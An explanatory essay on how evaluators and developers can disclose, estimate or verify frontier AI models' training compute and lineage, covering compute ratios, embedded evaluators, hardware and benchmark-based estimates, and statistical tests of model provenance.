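In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI are still too immature for evaluators just to verify or audit companies' claims, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Compute is easier to standardise than alignment because developers can at least agree on what to count. Cotra's argument applies more strongly to compute multipliers and forecasts, where experts may disagree about the method as well as the number.

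### Ways to share figures without publishing everything

A developer could publish the ratio of its new model's compute to its last model's, without disclosing either total. Giving the ratio as a range would reveal less to competitors. Suppose OpenAI had said that effective compute for Codex-Max was between one and three times that of GPT-5. By the rough formula used earlier, METR would have expected a time horizon between 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 53 minutes. The measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes falls within that range, and readers could have judged how strong the check was.

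Developers could start publishing ratios of training compute between models immediately, since Anthropic already calculates them and has shared them privately. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a scale-up figure in the 2025 evaluations. The main drawback is that a competitor who learns the total for one model could use a complete series of ratios to calculate the totals for all the others. Publishing ranges would limit this leak because the uncertainty grows as the ranges are multiplied together.

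Developers can also show exact figures to a small group. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's capabilities, evaluation dates and developer, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They work on separate copies of the analysis software, and METR logs slips and near-misses. Staff also have to avoid confirming what they don't have access to, because others could then work out by elimination what they do have access to.

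These procedures are already in routine use. METR had earned a basic security certification by February 2026 and arranges security tests or audits at least once a year. However, the procedures also mean that fewer people can find mistakes. In the 2025 Anthropic review, METR at first restricted the material to a small team and could share information about the report with the rest of its core staff only later. Separate teams may also be unable to compare figures from different companies, which would be one of the best ways to notice an implausible scale-up.

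Anthropic has gone further by placing evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. The November assessment shows the limits of this freedom, because a company can still remove the facts that support a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

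Embedded evaluation is still new, but it lets evaluators compare a compute figure with other records. For example, an evaluator could check the developer's 6ND calculation against chip-hours. The run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips for 35 days, or 16.8 million chip-hours. A developer that reported half the true compute would have to explain what the chips did for the other 8.4 million chip-hours. This check would catch large omissions, as long as the evaluator could see the records for all the developer's data centres.

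Evaluators also regularly publish notes on redactions. Under its October 2026 approach, METR has the right to say whether a company removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. The notes would be more useful if they also included the type of figure missing and whether it had raised or lowered METR's estimate. That may not always be possible. METR says some of the November redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

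The least mature approach is technical verification, which would let an evaluator confirm a compute claim without trusting the developer. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in three steps:

1. Chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including its checkpoints, data and settings.
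3. An inspector checks that the fingerprints match the record, then repeats short sections of the training to see whether one checkpoint really leads to the next.

Repeating a few sections of a training run can take little compute. If an inspector divided a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 equal sections and repeated ten chosen at random, the check would use 1% of the original compute, or about eight hours on the same chips. The inspector would have an 89% chance of choosing at least one misdescribed section if the developer had misdescribed a fifth of them, but only about a 10% chance if it had misdescribed 1%.

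The inspector also has to know about all the relevant chips, because rerunning the declared sections of training can't reveal training that the developer left out. Exact repetition is difficult too, because tiny rounding differences between runs can grow. The inspector therefore has to accept a small mismatch, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2022 paper, demonstrated such attacks on an earlier scheme for proving that somebody had trained a model.

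Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show an inspector the weights or data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for neural network training. For an image model with 10 million parameters, proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. The earlier example model has 20,000 times as many active parameters, and each of its training steps would process millions of tokens, so this method is far too slow for a frontier run.

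## Estimating compute and lineage from outside

When a developer discloses nothing, an evaluator must rely on public estimates, which are scarce for recent models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that researchers can't produce even a rough compute figure for half of the models that Our World in Data tracks. The gaps are mostly at the frontier, where almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. No company has directly reported a figure for any model on Ritchie's timeline of leaders.

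### From chips and training time to FLOP

Most existing estimates come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that its researchers prefer to count operations from a model's design and data, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing utilisation. But leading developers rarely publish parameter and token counts, so a hardware estimate is often the only option. The researchers then use the hardware formula given earlier, with a peak speed that depends on the number format and a utilisation that is typically 30–50% for large runs.

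For ImageGPT, an early model that completes pictures, OpenAI wrote that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. It did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, since a major company trained the model in 2020, and a V100 then peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

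Epoch AI sets its error ranges by the quality of the inputs, not by the method:

| Rating | 90% range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10× either way | Another input is also unclear, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31× either way | Nearly every input is a credible guess |

The rating covers the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and dataset size. A compute estimate can therefore be more certain than its rating suggests. GPT-4's entry is rated Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilisation, that gives a narrow range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its accuracy depends on the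 leaked data.

GPT-4.5 is a better example of how the uncertainties combine. Epoch AI estimated that the model trained for 90 to 165 days on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, basing the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the calculation below treats 30–50% utilisation the same way. It also assumes 16-bit training, for which an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second.

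| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | 9.3 | 26 | 71 |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, the 80% range is about 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI trained partly with 8-bit numbers, the true figure could be up to twice as high.

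### Parameter counts from price and speed

Outsiders can also try to work out a model's size from what it costs to run. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so

N ≈ (cost per token / chip cost per second) × peak FLOP per second × utilisation / 2

A model's price is a poor guide to its size because customers can't see what it costs to run. Suppose a company charges $15 per million tokens and rents chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second at $2 an hour. If its profit margin is between 40% and 80%, and its utilisation while generating text is between 5% and 20%, the model could have between 135 billion and 1.6 trillion active parameters. Generation speed helps a little, because the chips have to read the active weights from memory at each step. But a company can speed up a large model by spreading it over more chips, or by using a small model to draft text for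 the large one to check.

Errors in size then grow when the estimator converts size to compute. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the number of tokens is r times the number of active parameters, the 6ND rule becomes

C = 6 × r × N²

The twelvefold range in parameters becomes a 144-fold range in compute, even if the estimator knows r exactly.

A public guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir_Nesov describes an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, Vladimir_Nesov assumed lower utilisation and revised the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets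 of assumptions are plausible, but their results differ fourfold. The revised estimate is also not independent evidence, because Vladimir_Nesov chose its assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a more exact method to measure a model's width through its public API. The width is the length h of the internal list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can vary in only h independent directions, so counting those directions gives the width. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models and also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Knowing the width narrows down the parameter count considerably. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, so the method is no longer available.

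### Benchmark scores read backwards

When there is little information about a model's hardware or design, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They then find the amount of compute at which each curve matches the model's score. To check the estimate, they leave out some scores and see whether it stays about the same. They also combine it with whatever is known about the developer's chips.

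This works best among models with similar methods. For leading models from 2024, the researchers fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method is much less accurate for reasoning models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's December figures, lists GPT-4o and o1 with the same pretraining loss of about 0.904 but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. At the earlier rate of 5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, the gap implies that o1 used 22 times as much compute. Yet o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so an estimate based on o1's score would be about 20 times too high.

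An evaluator can't use a compute estimate derived from a benchmark score to judge whether that score is on trend. Epoch AI warns against using entries with such estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, and labels them so that users can filter them out.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the figure of 10^27

Developers' later statements allow a few checks on outside estimates. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the chip price used earlier, $20–50 million buys about 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI later placed the model below three times GPT-4's compute, which is consistent with these figures, but Anthropic's statement was already public by then, so the estimate may not be independent.

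Mythos Preview is a harder case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had trained it with around 10^27 FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's overall compute supply, and the figure was also close to what Epoch AI's long-term trend predicted.

A company's chip supply limits how large a training run can be, but it doesn't show how much of the supply went into one model. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need nearly five months. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half its chips for three months, because it also needs them for experiments and for serving users. Overlooking those other uses will make the estimate for every model too high.

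That may be partly why Kaplan could write in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The statement makes 10^27 less likely for Mythos Preview but still possible, since the largest models may be exceptions. Anthropic also didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, so Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations for most of the models released in 2026 may not cover it.

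So at least three cases are still open. The last column compares each with 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the revised guess for the Opus 4 models.

| Mythos Preview's actual compute | Error in the 10^27 estimate | Scale-up from Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^26 | More than 10× too high | Below 1.4× |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3.3× too high | 4× |
| 10^27 | None | 14× |

If methods had improved at their usual pace, Anthropic would have needed about six times as much raw compute to produce the jump in capability. The second and third cases fall on either side of that number, and in the first, better methods would have produced nearly all of the gain. Public estimates can't distinguish between these cases.

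### Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Outsiders can sometimes rank two models by training compute more confidently than they can estimate how much either one used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less, which would make it the first numbered GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor.

Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data, and OpenAI faced pressure from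 competitors to release something soon.

Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. It thought GPT-5 had probably used more compute overall once experiments were included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Later evidence mostly supports the ranking. SemiAnalysis reported that the GPT-5 series used GPT-4o's base model, and in oaoage's table GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o (about 0.876 against 0.904). The main uncertainty is how much compute reinforcement learning used. If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining in September 2024 and grew tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it would have reached 5.6 times pretraining by GPT-5's release eleven months later. If pretraining the base model took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, the total would be 1.7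 × 10^26, which is below the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 but within its range. The ranking is probably right, but calling it "very likely" assumes that reinforcement learning compute grew more slowly than that.

OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model, which also makes it hard to check Epoch AI's other prediction, that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### What a threefold error does to a scale-up

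Suppose outsiders estimate that training one model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training its successor took 2 × 10^26, and that each estimate could be off by a factor of three. The central estimate is that compute grew by a factor of 4. If the errors go in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 4/9, meaning that compute fell, or as high as 36.

Those extremes are unlikely. If the threefold ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the ratio is a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, in either direction. The next table shows the same calculation for Epoch AI's wider ratings.

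| Error on each estimate | 90% range around a scale-up of 4 | Estimate needed for 95% confidence that the true scale-up exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.85 to 19 | 19 |
| 10× | 0.15 to 104 | 104 |
| 31× | 0.03 to 510 | 510 |

An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether a developer had crossed a fourfold trigger like Anthropic's old one unless the increase was enormous. It would be even harder because that trigger was defined in terms of effective compute, which also counts gains from better methods. Those gains are uncertain, with estimates from 1 to 50 times a year, so over six months they could multiply effective compute by anything from 1 to 7.

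The ratio between two models' compute is more certain when the estimates share the same errors. If the estimator assumed the same utilisation for both models and was wrong about both, the mistake cancels out in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the range around 4 narrows to between 2 and 8. Comparing models from one company, estimated in the same way, is therefore more reliable than combining figures from different sources. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the trigger had been met.

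Rough compute estimates are more useful when they are far from a fixed threshold. The 80% range for GPT-4.5 lies entirely above 10^26 FLOP, so the model probably passed the American states' threshold and almost certainly passed the EU's. Rough estimates can also help identify a test score that is far lower than expected. By the rough formula, a 4.7-fold error in the scale-up changes the expected time horizon by a factor of 2.9, which is not much more than the usual error in measuring the horizon itself.

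### Clues to a model's lineage

An outsider can look for signs that two models share a base, but most of the signs that are easy to check are ambiguous. Tokenizers are the simplest to compare, because many APIs report how many tokens a text contains. If two models divide a set of odd strings differently, they probably come from different pretraining runs, since a model learns its weights for one particular vocabulary. Matching tokenizers are much weaker evidence of a shared base. OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had its own, much larger pretraining run.

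The knowledge cutoff can mislead in the other direction, by making an old base look new. An evaluator can estimate the cutoff by asking about events month by month and seeing where the answers get worse. OpenAI's documentation gives a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o and September 2024 for GPT-5, but the two models could still share a base, as SemiAnalysis reported, if OpenAI continued pretraining it on newer text. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir_Nesov thinks it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this.

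Shared mistakes, such as the same wrong answer to an obscure question or the same odd phrase, can also suggest that two models are related. They may come from shared weights, shared training text, or one model having trained on the other's output. For example, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which may reflect ChatGPT output in its training text but doesn't make it a descendant of an OpenAI model.

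Published loss curves have recently become another source of evidence. Nearly equal losses, like those of GPT-4o and o1, are consistent with a shared base model, while a sudden drop suggests a new pretraining run or better methods. From Anthropic's curve, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Opus 5.5 benefited from new methods and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining. An evaluator could use such guesses to decide what to ask Anthropic, but they are too weak to justify skipping a test.

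### Statistical tests of descent

With access to both sets of weights, an evaluator can get a much firmer answer. Sally Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their method uses the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically and was just as likely to arise from a random start. The test works as follows:

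1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the units of one model many times and measure the similarity again each time.
3. Count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar as the original.

If none of 99 copies matches the original's similarity, independent models would produce this result at most 1 time in 100. This holds whatever text the models trained on, so training two models separately on the same data doesn't make them look related. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, including fine-tuned ones. A second version of the test doesn't give exact probabilities but works when the architecture has changed. It could show how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B. Such a link could decide whether California's law counts a large model's compute towards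 a small one.

Evaluators of closed models usually see only outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić and colleagues send the same prompts to a suspected descendant, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with the others, their test counts it as derived. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs. A negative result is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model has a new base.

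The number of prompts matters. Suppose a model picks the same next token as its parent 60% of the time and as an unrelated model 50% of the time. With 100 prompts, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 4.5 standard errors.

A developer that has kept the order of its training data can run a stronger test of whether another model's outputs show descent from its own model. Models retain text from late in training slightly better, and their descendants inherit this pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to test more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match by chance was around 1 in 100 million or less. The test requires the probabilities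 that the suspect model assigns to pieces of text, which many companies' APIs do not provide.

*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower question of whether a released model is the same as the one an evaluator tested, by comparing samples of text. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, its test detected a range of changes to a model with a median success rate of 77%. Of 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

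Further training weakens all output-based tests, because each round moves the descendant's answers away from the parent's. The published error rates come from small models, mostly with fairly light fine-tuning. They may be much too low for a frontier model whose reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining.

Distillation causes the opposite problem, because a student that learns from a teacher's answers will resemble it in an output test even if the two share no weights. The weight test would correctly show that they are independent, since the student started from its own random values, but it would miss the source of much of the student's ability. If an evaluator could run both tests, matching outputs and unrelated weights would be a good sign of distillation.

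An experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) may offer a way to test for shared lineage without access to the weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. It did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and an OpenAI developer told the researchers that these two share the same initial weights. The method is still unproven as a lineage test, and it requires permission to fine-tune the suspected model.

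For closed models, the most practical option may be for the developer to run the weight test and report only the result, which would reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods. The result would establish whether two models share a starting point, but the evaluator would still have to ask how much training separates them.
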